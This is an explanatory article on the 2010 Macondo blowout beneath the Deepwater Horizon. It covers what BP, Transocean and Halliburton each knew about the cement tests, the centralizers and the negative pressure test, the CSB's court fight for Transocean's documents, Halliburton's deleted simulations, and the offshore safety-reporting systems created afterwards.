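# Offshore oil and gas safety data sharing after Deepwater Horizon

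## What happened at the Macondo well, and who was responsible for what?

Companies that drill for oil and gas in United States waters report accidents, equipment failures and close calls through several channels. Some are compulsory and go to the federal safety regulator. The industry's trade association runs another, and a federal statistical agency collects reports through a third, concealing which company sent what. Most of these channels were set up in the years after 20 April 2010, when the Macondo well, about fifty miles off Louisiana, blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died, and oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico (the Gulf of America in US government documents since 2025) for 87 days.

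The well lay on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS), the seabed under federal jurisdiction. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) called the blowout the nation's most catastrophic offshore disaster. Equipment failed and investigators blamed individuals, but repeated reviews traced the causes to management, organizations and regulation.

### Operator, contractors and regulator

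An oil company that buys the right to drill a block of seabed becomes the block's operator, the company legally responsible for what happens there. The operator at Macondo was the British company BP, which held 65% of the lease. Its partners Anadarko and MOEX held the rest. Operators seldom do the drilling themselves. BP's onshore engineers designed the well and specified in detail how to drill it, and BP hired contractors for the physical work. Only seven of the 126 people on the rig that day were BP employees, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the inquiry President Obama set up. The most senior were two "well site leaders", who worked alternating twelve-hour shifts and made important drilling decisions on BP's behalf.

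The drilling contractor Transocean owned the rig, employed most of the crew and maintained the equipment for controlling the well. BP paid $533,495 a day for the rig, or about $1 million a day including fuel and services, so an extra hour of testing cost it more than $40,000. Halliburton, another contractor, designed the cement and pumped it into the well, while its subsidiary Sperry monitored the fluids coming back up. Cameron had built the rig's blowout preventer. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), Cameron had no direct contract with BP for the device.

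The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a division of the Department of the Interior, oversaw all of them. MMS approved BP's exploration plan and its permit to drill, and departures from the standard rules also needed its approval. The Coast Guard was responsible for marine safety.

No single company handled the whole job, and what each knew before the accident differed considerably. Offshore work is still divided this way. The National Academies found that contractors carry out 80 percent or more of it. Yet the regulator can require a safety management system only from operators.

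### Barriers, kicks and blowouts

Oil and gas in a deepwater reservoir are under pressure, often more than 10,000 pounds per square inch, and will flow up a well unless something stops them. A barrier is equipment or a procedure that prevents this flow or limits the harm from it. The main barrier during drilling is "mud", a heavy fluid that fills the well and whose weight counters the reservoir's pressure. Crews line the hole with steel pipe, and cement holds the pipe in place and seals off the rock at the bottom.

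A kick is an unplanned flow of fluids from the rock into the well. The crew can recognize one when more fluid comes out of the well than they are pumping in. They then close the well and pump down heavier mud. They have to be quick because gas expands as it rises. Ten barrels at a depth of 5,000 feet can become more than a thousand at the surface.

If nobody stops a kick, it becomes a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from the well. Engines and electrical equipment on the rig can easily ignite the gas.

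The blowout preventer is a stack of valves fixed to the top of the well on the seabed. The Deepwater Horizon's was nearly 57 feet tall and weighed about 400 tons. Some of its parts close around the drillpipe, and one, the blind shear ram, cuts through the pipe and seals the hole completely. The rams take between 40 seconds and a minute to close.

A negative pressure test checks the cement at the bottom of the well. The crew replaces some of the mud with lighter seawater, so that fluid from the reservoir can enter the well if the cement leaks. They then bleed the pressure down to zero. The pressure stays there if the cement is sound, and rises again if fluid is entering the well.

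A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could have done so in slightly different circumstances, such as a kick that a crew notices late but still shuts in. Someone has to judge how slight a difference counts. Near misses let an industry learn without suffering serious harm. Transocean had recently had a near miss much like Macondo but had not told the Deepwater Horizon's crew what it had learned.

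Safety specialists also distinguish process safety, which means preventing blowouts, fires and large releases of oil or gas, from personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and dropped objects. The difference matters for data collection because small injuries are common enough to count, while blowouts are rare. A company's injury rate can improve for years while its cementing gets worse. The National Academies judged that offshore process safety practice had lagged behind that of other high-hazard industries.

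### 20 April 2010

Drilling stopped on 9 April at 18,360 feet below sea level, short of the planned depth but in rock that held plenty of oil. BP decided to plug the well so that a production facility could extract the oil later, a procedure called temporary abandonment. Federal rules required a cement plug in the upper part of the well, with its top no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked for permission to put the plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, and MMS agreed. BP also chose to set the plug in seawater, so the crew had to remove more than 8,000 feet of mud before setting it. Until the plug was in place, the cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold back the reservoir almost alone, with the blowout preventer as a backup.

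The crew tested the well twice on 20 April. The first test, which raises the pressure inside the well to check for outward leaks, gave a good result, but it could not check the cement at the bottom. That required a negative pressure test, which BP's plan included although MMS rules did not require it. The written instructions gave the test a single sentence, and neither BP nor Transocean had told the crew what result would count as a failure. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the crew checked the well four times over three hours and saw something unexpected each time. Pressure kept returning to the drillpipe after they had bled it off. Some experienced Transocean crew members offered an explanation that the National Commission's chief counsel later called "facially implausible". BP's well site leaders accepted it, and the crew recorded a pass. The National Academies concluded that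 the decision to continue with the abandonment despite these repeated readings set off the accident.

At 8:00 that evening the crew began to pump out the rest of the mud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (2014), identified a first anomaly in the readings between 9:01 and 9:08, a second by 9:14 and a pressure spike at 9:17. The crew kept pumping, and every barrel of mud they removed let the reservoir flow faster. Oil and gas had been entering the well for almost an hour when mud burst onto the rig floor.

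The crew then closed parts of the blowout preventer, one of which sealed the well at 9:47. By then a great deal of gas was above the preventer, in the mile of pipe that led up to the rig. The rig's diverter could send the flow overboard or into a tank that separates gas from mud. It was set for the tank, which could not handle the flow. The first explosion came at 9:49. Eleven men died and at least seventeen others were injured. The survivors escaped to a nearby supply vessel.

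After the explosion, a crew member pressed the button that should have cut the pipe, sealed the well and released the rig, but nothing happened. The blowout preventer's automatic backup also failed to seal the well, and the official accounts disagree about why. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that pressure in the well had buckled the drillpipe, which kept the preventer from sealing. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that poor maintenance had disabled the automatic function. A working preventer would probably have sealed the well too late to protect the men on the rig, because the gas that exploded had already passed it, but it might well have prevented the spill.

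The rig burned until the morning of 22 April, then capsized and sank, and the pipe connecting it to the well broke. Oil flowed until 15 July, when engineers capped the well after several failed attempts. In September they permanently sealed the well with cement, using a second well drilled to meet it underground.

Large civil penalties under the Clean Water Act depended on how much oil escaped. The government estimated 4.9 million barrels, a figure repeated in press coverage such as The Christian Science Monitor's *BP grossly negligent in 2010 oil spill, judge says*. The figures presented to the court ranged from about 3.2 million to 5 million barrels. In January 2015 Judge Carl Barbier found that 4.0 million barrels had left the reservoir. Ships had collected about 810,000 of them before they reached the sea, leaving 3.19 million barrels that entered the Gulf.

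Barbier had already assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, and the same court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015) repeated those shares. He found BP grossly negligent, which raised the maximum penalty, and the two contractors negligent. The split follows the contracts fairly closely, since BP had designed the well and supervised the test, while Transocean's crew had monitored the gauges and maintained the blowout preventer.

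### The end of the Minerals Management Service

MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, enforced safety and environmental rules on those same companies, and collected the money they owed. That money came to about $13 billion a year, roughly 95% of the Department of the Interior's revenue, which gave MMS an obvious reason to keep leasing. When the department announced the agency's break-up, it described MMS as having "three conflicting missions".

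On the safety side, MMS collected exploration plans, permit applications and spill response plans, and it had enough accident records to study them for patterns, which it did at least once. Its 2007 study of offshore blowouts between 1992 and 2006 found that cementing was the most common contributing factor. Three years later, its rules still did not require the one test that would show whether the cement at the bottom of a well had sealed. (They now do, and operators must submit the procedure and pass criteria for approval.) A shortage of data was therefore only part of the problem at Macondo, since MMS had not turned the finding it already had into a rule. The National Commission's chief counsel said that the regulations of April 2010 had little to do with the problems that caused the blowout, and that MMS staff lacked the training and experience to judge whether a project like this one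 was safe.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed the order to break up MMS on 19 May 2010, while the well was still flowing. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October. The rest of the agency operated under a new name until 1 October 2011, when it became two bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety. In July 2026, the department reunited leasing and safety in the Marine Minerals Administration. gCaptain had earlier reported the plan in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*.

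The main channels for safety information date from the first few years after the blowout:

- **October 2010:** the Department of the Interior publishes the rule that obliges every OCS operator to run a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a documented safety programme; it revises the rule in April 2013.
- **2011:** the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, sets up the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) to audit, measure and share safety practice among its members.
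- **1 October 2011:** the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) takes over as the offshore safety regulator, and with that as the recipient of operators' compulsory incident reports.
- **2013:** BSEE and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), a federal statistical agency, agree to build SafeOCS, a confidential system that now takes in both near misses and equipment failures.

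## What did BP, Transocean and Halliburton each know that the others did not?

In the four months before the blowout, each company learned something that might have made the Deepwater Horizon crew more careful on 20 April. Transocean knew that a well under another of its rigs, in the North Sea, had flowed unexpectedly after a pressure test reassured that rig's crew. Halliburton had laboratory results showing that its cement was unstable. BP knew that it had fitted fewer supports around the pipe than Halliburton had calculated were needed.

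The information went unused for three reasons. Sometimes a company did not share it with a partner, though not necessarily on purpose. Sometimes a company sent it, but the partner either did not read it or read it and went ahead anyway. The rest stayed inside one company and never reached the people on the rig. An incident reporting system can spread a lesson that one company has kept to itself, but it can do little when an engineer has already received a warning and ignored it.

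### Two earlier warnings

On 23 December 2009, oil and gas came up a North Sea well beneath the Sedco 711, a Transocean rig leased by Shell. The Guardian (2010) reported that the blowout preventer worked, that Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated, and that Transocean wrote an internal report, which the BBC later obtained. *Transocean Withheld Internal Report That Proved Fatal For Deepwater Horizon 11* (2010) reports that the crew had been replacing heavy mud with seawater, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew would do on 20 April. This detail needs some caution because it comes from a post on an injury-claims website, though the post cites company documents. But gCaptain's *transocean probe blames decisions* also quotes official investigators, who called the North Sea event "eerily similar" to Macondo and criticized Transocean for not passing the lessons to its crew.

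The lesson was that crews who think a test has proved the well safe stop looking for signs that it isn't. Fred Bartlit, chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, cited investigations of two 2009 blowouts, one in the North Sea and one in the Timor Sea. They found that a successful negative pressure test had "blinkered" rig personnel, or that a barrier had given them too much comfort.

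Crews had some reason to relax at this stage of a job. Bartlit also cited a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico. Most happened during drilling, and only one happened while a crew was abandoning a well. Anyone who knew only those figures would have expected little trouble on 20 April, and hearing about one well that flowed after drilling had stopped would have helped correct that expectation.

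The other warning came from Macondo. On 8 March 2010 the Deepwater Horizon's crew took about 30 minutes to notice a kick, according to a federal investigation panel quoted in gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*. BP and Transocean both knew about the kick, but neither had an explanation for the delay because BP did not investigate it. Six weeks later the rig's crew missed another kick for almost an hour.

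The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that the Chemical Safety Board had found that BP and Transocean both had earlier near misses with lessons for Macondo. Transocean said it was gratified that the board recognized its commitment to personal safety and would review recommendations on process safety.

### Halliburton's cement tests

The rock at the bottom of the Macondo well was weak, and heavy cement might have cracked it and leaked away. BP and Halliburton therefore chose foamed cement, which contains nitrogen bubbles that make it lighter. The bubbles have to stay small and evenly spread until the cement hardens. If they merge or escape, the hardened cement may be porous enough for oil and gas to pass through.

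A laboratory checks for this by foaming a sample, letting it set in a cylinder, and weighing the top and bottom separately. At Macondo both ends should have weighed 14.5 pounds per gallon. A heavier sample means that gas has escaped or that the technicians could not make a proper foam. Halliburton's laboratory in Louisiana ran the test four times. For three of the tests, technicians "conditioned" the cement by mixing it for a while before adding the gas.

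| Approximate test date, 2010 | Top (lb/gal) | Bottom (lb/gal) | Conditioning | When BP got the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | None | Not before the cement job |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 2 hours | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | 1.5 hours | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 3 hours | 26 April |

When BP pumped the cement on the night of 19 April, it had received only one of four foam test results, and that one was a clear failure. Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer who designed the cement, had attached the result to an email on 8 March. On 1 April Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, asked for new tests well in advance because the job was important, and Gagliano sent him the same report again. On 17 April Gagliano sent two more laboratory reports. Neither included a foam test, although Halliburton had by then finished the test of 13 April.

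Halliburton withheld some results, but BP also overlooked the one it had. The failure was hard to see in Halliburton's report, which gave the figures without a summary or a pass mark and wrongly stated that the sample had not been conditioned. But BP had people who could have interpreted it, including a cementing expert who had warned Morel on 8 March that foam posed "significant stability challenges" in this kind of well. On 17 April Morel asked for a change to the cement recipe that would give the crew more time to pump. He accepted that it might cause trouble with the nitrogen, but did not ask for a foam test of the new recipe. A BP representative later told Bartlit's team that the company had not appreciated how much the foam tests mattered.

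Halliburton disputed most of this. It argued that the February tests showed little about the final cement, which contained about half as much retarder, the chemical that delays setting. That is a fair point about the cement, but it does not explain why Halliburton kept a failing recipe in February. The mix that failed the April test was almost identical to the one that went into the well. Halliburton said its laboratory had run that test incorrectly, but would not produce a witness to explain how.

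The 18 April test is harder to judge. Its result was only half a pound over the target, which Halliburton counted as a pass. Experts told Bartlit's team that conditioning the cement by mixing it for three hours before foaming had made the test more likely to succeed, and that rig crews do not usually mix it for that long. Halliburton said the test was complete by 4:14 p.m. on 19 April, more than three hours before pumping began, but offered no evidence that anyone had looked at the result by then.

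It is also unclear what the laboratory tested. In October 2010 Halliburton said that the successful test had used a different mix from the final one, and that nobody had run a foam stability test on the final mix, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tests warned of cement troubles before BP oil well blowout in Gulf*. Bartlit's report describes the sample as having slightly less retarder than the final recipe in one passage and the same amount in another. Halliburton's account does little to help its case, because it would mean that the company pumped a foam whose stability it had never checked.

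BP's 2010 internal investigation report concluded that nitrogen had probably escaped from the cement. BP had an interest in that conclusion, and its consultants had to use substitutes for Halliburton's proprietary additives. Chevron then ran nine tests for the commission with ingredients that Halliburton supplied, and could not make a stable foam. Bartlit judged the cement "very likely unstable". The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded more cautiously that the tests cast doubt on the foam's stability but did not reproduce conditions in the well. Nobody has established exactly why the cement failed, but BP went ahead without test results that it would have wanted to see.

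### Six centralizers

A centralizer is a fitting that holds steel pipe in the middle of the hole. If the pipe sits to one side, cement tends to flow up the wider gap and leave mud behind in the narrower one. Gas can later travel through that channel of mud. BP's January 2010 plan called for at least 11 centralizers on the last string of pipe, but its engineers did not start ordering them until March 31. The supplier, Weatherford, had six in stock.

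Gagliano worked in BP's Houston offices, on the same floor as the Macondo team. On 15 April he put measurements of the actual hole into Halliburton's computer model, which predicted that six centralizers would leave channels in the cement. Ten would leave fewer and 21 fewer still. He told BP's engineers that afternoon, and they had 15 more centralizers flown to the rig by helicopter the next morning.

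John Guide, who led BP's wells team, then decided not to use the centralizers. They relied on separate collars to stay in place, and BP had recently had trouble with that design. Guide feared that a loose centralizer would jam the pipe before it reached the bottom. He also noted that fitting the centralizers would take ten hours of expensive rig time. Nobody asked the Weatherford technician, whom BP had flown out with the equipment, how likely a jam was.

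BP told neither Weatherford nor Halliburton about the decision. Gagliano heard about it from a Halliburton colleague on the rig and asked BP to confirm it, but got no reply. He ran the model again on 18 April, and this time it predicted a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow. He attached the report to an email to BP at nine that evening, but the crew had started lowering the pipe into the well at 3:30 that morning. The next day he spoke to Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, about possible channels. Walz raised it with Guide, and BP went ahead with six.

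This warning got through, at least in part, but it was easy to underrate. The report showed the predicted channels as unexplained jagged lines on a diagram of the well, and Gagliano's emails did not stress the problem. He later told congressional investigators that he had recommended 21 centralizers but "did not think there would be a well control issue". Engineers at both companies thought that, at worst, they would have to pump in more cement as a repair. Apparently nobody at either company connected the centralizers with the chance of a blowout.

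The companies still disagreed about whether the centralizers mattered. Halliburton said using so few had caused the cement to fail. BP's 2010 report said the decision "likely did not contribute", and BP pointed to errors in the model. Gagliano had assumed seven centralizers rather than six, spaced them evenly when BP had not, and used the wrong reservoir pressure. Bartlit's team accepted neither account. Ten months after the blowout, Halliburton had not produced a corrected run, so the team suspected the results would not help the company. BP had relied on an earlier run with incomplete data when it chose the well design, and lost faith in the model only when it did not like the result.

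Transocean knew none of this. BP never told it that Halliburton had recommended more centralizers, or that the cement job combined many other risks, including a small volume of cement and a slow pumping rate. No one at BP seems to have listed all the risks together. After Guide's decision, one BP engineer wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story" to a colleague.

Transocean based much of its defense on such decisions. In its 2011 internal report, Transocean blamed a succession of them, many made by BP in the last two weeks, according to OE Digital's *Transocean's Macondo report pins blame on BP*. Transocean also argued that its crew would have been more alert if BP had told it about the risks to the cement. But Bartlit thought the crew would probably have dismissed such a warning once it believed the well had passed its negative pressure test.

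### Reading the negative pressure test

BP's and Transocean's people were looking at the same gauges during the negative pressure test, but they had no agreed way to interpret the readings. Neither company had a standard procedure for the test. Another rig, the Marianas, had done the previous one at Macondo, and its crew had used a different method. On 20 April Morel and Bob Kaluza, one of BP's two well site leaders, each asked an engineer from the mud contractor M-I SWACO how the Deepwater Horizon had done the test before. The fullest written instructions came from a mud engineer, who was mainly working out how much fluid to pump. The instructions did not cover what pressures to expect or what to do about unusual ones.

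BP had also complicated the test. To keep the mud and seawater apart, the crew pumped in 454 barrels of thick fluid made from leftover materials, which BP had never used or tested for that purpose. Some of it leaked below the blowout preventer and may have clogged the kill line, a narrow side pipe that leads into the well. During the second test, the kill line showed no pressure while the drillpipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch. The readings should have matched because both pipes led to the same place, but the crew and the well site leaders accepted the kill line's reading of zero. Later analysis found that the drillpipe would have shown roughly 1,400 if there had been no cement at the bottom of the well.

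Others at BP knew how to handle the test better. Some well site leaders routinely calculated the expected pressures before a test, and one said he always stayed on the rig floor from the preparations until he signed off on the result. Kaluza did neither. Engineers in Houston could have helped, but neither company required staff on the rig to call them before accepting a result. Shortly before 9 p.m., Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer, called the rig with the well's data on his screen. Don Vidrine, the other well site leader, told him there had been problems with the test but they had resolved them. Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone discussed the test with BP's shore staff again.

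BP and Transocean each thought the other should have known what to do. BP's engineering managers said Transocean's crew knew how to run a negative pressure test and should have needed only brief instructions. Transocean replied that its men were tradesmen rather than engineers and relied on BP for the final judgment. Bartlit found this inconsistent, because the test essentially creates the conditions for a kick and checks whether one occurs, and Transocean expected the same men to recognize kicks during drilling. Transocean also challenged three BP employees' claim that its crew had explained away the pressure in a conversation about the test. The Transocean men at the center of that conversation died in the explosion.

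In May 2008, BP's drilling managers saw a presentation on a plan to remedy some of this confusion by setting out in detail which risks and barriers BP would manage and which the contractor would. BP did not adopt the plan, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

### What a reporting system could have changed

The Sedco 711 incident in the North Sea was the best chance for a reporting system to help. The event was over, it had clearly shown that a successful test can mislead, and nearly four months remained before the Macondo test. Transocean could have told its own crews without outside help, but it was less likely to reach BP's well site leaders, who had the final say on the test and whose company had no part in Shell's well. An industry-wide channel could have reached both groups if it carried reports from British waters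 to American ones. The lesson concerned the test itself, unlike a warning about the cement, which Bartlit thought the crew would have dismissed after a successful test.

It is less certain that reporting the March kick would have helped. A report form with a question about why the crew took half an hour to notice the kick might have led BP to do the investigation it skipped. But someone would still have had to find the cause and retrain the crew within six weeks.

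Halliburton finished the 13 April cement test only about four days before the job, too late for any industry-wide reporting system to collect and circulate the results. BP could have solved the problem itself by refusing to pump until it saw a passing test. A shared record of earlier cement problems might have made BP more demanding, but it already had similar information. In 2007 it had hired consultants to review Halliburton's work on another project in the Gulf. They found that the first foam design had been unstable and that the laboratory's reports were often incomplete and hard to evaluate. Bartlit's team saw no sign that BP had pressed Halliburton to improve.

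BP already had the February test results and the gas-flow model, so more reporting would not have helped, but a pass mark beside each figure or a plain summary on the first page might have. BP's managers knew of the general problem. They heard in a presentation on 14 April, six days before the blowout, that early warnings of trouble in a well were usually present but "invisible in the mountain of data". At the time, BP was receiving Macondo's readings live in Houston but did not monitor them for signs of a kick.

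The negative pressure test needed a common written procedure that listed expected readings and defined failure. Incident reports would have been a slow way to develop one, because crews routinely ran the test differently from rig to rig, and a company has no incident to report until a test goes wrong.

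## Why did accident investigators have to go to court for information?

Most of what outsiders know about the cement tests, the centralizers and the pressure readings comes from official investigations after the blowout. One investigator, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), had to sue for evidence because Transocean refused to comply with its subpoenas. Transocean argued that Congress had not given the board authority over this kind of accident. The board won at every stage but did not receive some 280,000 documents until August 2013, more than three years after the explosion.

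### An investigator that cannot fine

Congress created the CSB in 1990 through amendments to the Clean Air Act, modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane and train crashes. The CSB investigates accidental releases of hazardous substances into the air, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026).

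Enforcement agencies mainly check whether a company broke a rule. The CSB can also look at causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or skipped maintenance. That freedom was useful at Macondo, where no federal rule required the negative pressure test.

Congress also barred anyone from using the board's conclusions, findings or recommendations in a suit for damages. This ought to make companies less afraid of a candid report. But the rule covers the board's own conclusions, and a company's lawyers may worry more about the emails and test results the company gives the board.

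Macondo was the CSB's first offshore investigation, as Insurance Journal's *Faulty Blowout Preventer Contributed to Deadly BP Spill* (2014) noted. The board usually investigates chemical plants and refineries. It claimed authority over this accident because of the gas, mostly methane, that came up the well. The board may investigate an accidental release "into the ambient air from a stationary source" if it kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage to property. The gas had exploded about two days before oil began to pour into the sea. The board therefore said it was investigating the gas release and explosion, not the spill.

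### The blowout preventer and the joint inquiry

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's first difficulties involved other investigations. The Coast Guard and the Department of the Interior were running a joint inquiry. After salvage crews raised the blowout preventer from the seabed, the inquiry had it examined at a NASA site near New Orleans. The engineering firm Det Norske Veritas did the work in two phases, the first for the joint inquiry and the second paid for by BP. According to the board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), the board and its engineers had no access to the second phase and obtained information from it only later. This was a problem because taking a machine apart changes it, so investigators who miss a test may not be able to repeat it.

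The order that set up the joint inquiry also left the CSB off its list of investigating agencies. Transocean later cited the omission as evidence that the CSB had no authority. Judge Lee Rosenthal disagreed, saying that the order showed only how other agencies understood the CSB's powers and that Transocean had not explained why several agencies couldn't investigate the same release.

### Transocean's case against the subpoenas

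The CSB sent Transocean five subpoenas between November 2010 and April 2011. It wanted everything Transocean's internal investigators had collected and everything the company had given the joint inquiry. Transocean supplied some of this material but refused in October 2011 to provide more, and the Justice Department sued in Houston on the board's behalf. *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso Regarding the Federal Appeals Court Action* says that BP and the other parties had cooperated.

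Transocean challenged the board's jurisdiction with three main arguments. It did not claim that the documents were secret or too expensive to copy.

Transocean first argued that the Deepwater Horizon was a ship and therefore not a "stationary source". The rig had no anchors, and eight thrusters ran constantly to hold it over the well. Rosenthal rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *United States of America vs. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* (2013). On appeal, Reavley (2014), writing for a 2–1 majority in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, agreed with her. Congress had written its own definition of a stationary source, which includes "installations" and "stationary activities" and does not exclude ships. Reavley added that the thrusters' purpose was to keep the rig in place. It had been at the site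 for about two months, connected to the wellhead by 5,000 feet of pipe.

Judge Jones dissented, comparing the decision to call the rig stationary to "holding a pig is a pony". She wrote that a hovering helicopter also stays in one place, but nobody would call it stationary. She feared that any ship or aircraft that leaked something while moored would now fall under both safety boards.

Transocean's next argument depended on a comma. Congress had forbidden the CSB to investigate "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate." Transocean argued that the comma made the ban cover all marine oil spills. The courts read "which" as "that", so the ban covered only spills the NTSB could investigate. Reavley conceded that Transocean might be right about the sentence in isolation, but the sentence before it uses "which" twice to mean "that". Both courts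 also accepted that the CSB was investigating the gas and not the spill.

Jones objected more persuasively here that crude oil gives off fumes, so almost any offshore spill releases gas into the air, and the exclusion would mean very little if the CSB could investigate whenever there were fumes. She also pointed out that the board had asked for everything Transocean had given the other agencies, including material on the spill. The gas and the oil had come up the same well because of the same mistakes, and no investigator could really have investigated them separately.

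Finally, Transocean argued that the NTSB did have authority over Macondo, which would exclude the CSB even on the narrower reading. Rosenthal considered each of the NTSB's powers. It can investigate major marine accidents in US territorial waters, but those waters end 12 nautical miles from shore and the well was about 50 miles out. It can investigate accidents to American ships anywhere, but the Deepwater Horizon was Swiss-owned and registered in the Marshall Islands. It can also investigate catastrophic accidents "related to" transportation. Rosenthal and the appeal court's majority thought a rig that had been drilling in one spot for weeks was not transporting anything, but Jones thought "related to" was broad enough to cover the accident.

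Among its smaller arguments, Transocean cited Environmental Protection Agency rules that exempt offshore sources. Rosenthal answered that those rules bind the owners of plants, not accident investigators. Transocean also claimed that air 50 miles out at sea is not "ambient" because the public cannot reach it, and she answered that gases travel.

Jones's reading of "stationary" is closer to ordinary English, but the majority's fits the purpose of the law better. Rosenthal found that without it, neither safety board could have investigated some serious accidents at sea. Jones did not accept that this gap mattered much at Macondo, where she counted at least seventeen investigations.

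### Thirty-one months

Rosenthal ruled for the board in March 2013. Transocean appealed and asked to withhold the documents until the appeal was over. In July the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused (*United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, 2013). By then Transocean had resisted for about thirty-one months, twenty-one of them in litigation. The judges found this "remarkable" in a company that claimed no privacy interest in the documents, many of which were already public. They also warned that with further delay the board might lose its chance to prevent a similar accident. Transocean said other agencies already had the information, but Rosenthal had found that some of the documents had not gone to any of them.

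Transocean handed over the documents in August 2013 but continued its appeal, which it lost in September 2014. In March 2015 the full Fifth Circuit voted 9 to 6 not to rehear the case. The Associated Press (2015) quoted a Transocean lawyer who complained that companies would face "one more federal agency among an already crowded field." He did not know whether Transocean would go to the Supreme Court.

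### What the CSB found

The board published two volumes on 5 June 2014 and a third in April 2016, six years after the accident. Transocean's resistance explains only part of the delay. The third volume came out 32 months after the company handed over its documents, and Moure-Eraso had hoped to present the remaining volumes to the board by June 2015. He acknowledged that the investigation had "severely taxed" a small agency. Before the first two volumes appeared, the Department of the Interior had issued its main safety management rule and revised it once.

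The CSB's most important finding in 2014 was that the drillpipe probably buckled in the first minutes of the blowout. Earlier investigators knew the pipe had bent but assumed this had happened days later, Drilling Contractor reported. On the CSB's account, the blind shear ram probably did close on the night of 20 April, but the pipe was off-center, and the blades punctured it without sealing the well (Mufson, 2014, *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*). The board also found two sets of faulty wiring and a dead battery (Borenstein, 2014, *Board*).

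Buckling was a danger on other rigs too. The CSB found that well-control manuals still in use at BP and Transocean recommended a procedure that could buckle the pipe and jam the preventer, according to Hart Energy. A spokesman for the American Petroleum Institute replied that regulators and the industry had already "exhaustively addressed" everything in the report, a claim that was hard to reconcile with the manuals' continued use. Transocean objected mainly to the board's comments on the company's safety culture.

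The CSB said it had given the first complete explanation of why the blowout preventer failed, though Judge Barbier had blamed poor maintenance. Still, the board raised a possibility that earlier investigators had missed and that crews on other rigs could act on.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2016 volume dealt with management, and its six key issues included safety performance indicators, organizational learning and corporate governance. Safety performance indicators are the figures companies use to judge whether they are getting safer, and what they count affects what managers notice.

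### Halliburton's deleted simulations

Halliburton blamed the cement failure on BP's decision to use six centralizers instead of 21. In May 2010 it set up an internal group to examine the blowout. The company's cementing technology director had a senior manager run two computer simulations of the Macondo cement job, one with six centralizers and one with 21. The simulations showed little difference between the two designs. The director told the manager to destroy the results, and he did.

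In June the director asked a more experienced employee to repeat the comparison. The employee reached the same conclusion, and the director told him to "get rid of" the comparison. Investigators later could not recover the original files. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence in Connection with Deepwater Horizon*, published in September 2013.

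The simulations were evidence against Halliburton's public position on centralizers, and other companies trying to learn from Macondo could have used them. If six centralizers were about as good as 21, engineers needed to examine other explanations more closely, including Halliburton's unstable cement. The simulations would not have settled the argument, though, because Halliburton was still developing the program that produced them.

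Halliburton pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, paid the maximum fine of $200,000 and accepted three years' probation, as DW's *Halliburton 'guilty' in BP spill* (2013) reported. The fine was about what BP had paid to hire the Deepwater Horizon for nine hours. Halliburton also gave $55 million to a wildlife foundation, which was not a condition of the plea.

The Justice Department did not give a motive for the deletions, but liability gave the companies a clear incentive to avoid creating or keeping damaging evidence. Each could reduce its share of the damages by showing that another had caused the accident, and an honest internal investigation might produce the evidence its opponents needed. A manager worried about this was safest not running the simulation at all. But liability can also encourage disclosure. Halliburton reported the deletions itself, and the judge gave it credit for that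 at sentencing.

Transocean may have wanted to keep another federal agency away from its rigs, which was the concern its lawyer raised in 2015. Fear of lawsuits explains its behavior less well, because BP had more to lose in court and, by the board's account, cooperated.

### Would confidentiality have helped?

Before the accident, Transocean had an internal report on its North Sea near miss but no pressing reason to show it to competitors or their customers. The company might have shared the lesson if it had been promised that nobody could trace the report to it or use the report in court. SafeOCS now offers companies a legally protected way to share such lessons confidentially.

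A promise of confidentiality protects companies much less after a disaster. Everyone knew which companies had worked on the Macondo well, so removing their names would not have hidden their identities. Investigators also needed to compare one company's records with another's, down to the hour someone sent an email. And a promise from one agency would not have stopped prosecutors or plaintiffs from demanding the same documents.

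Transocean refused to give the CSB information until a court ordered it to, even though the CSB could not fine the company and nobody could use the board's conclusions in a suit for damages.

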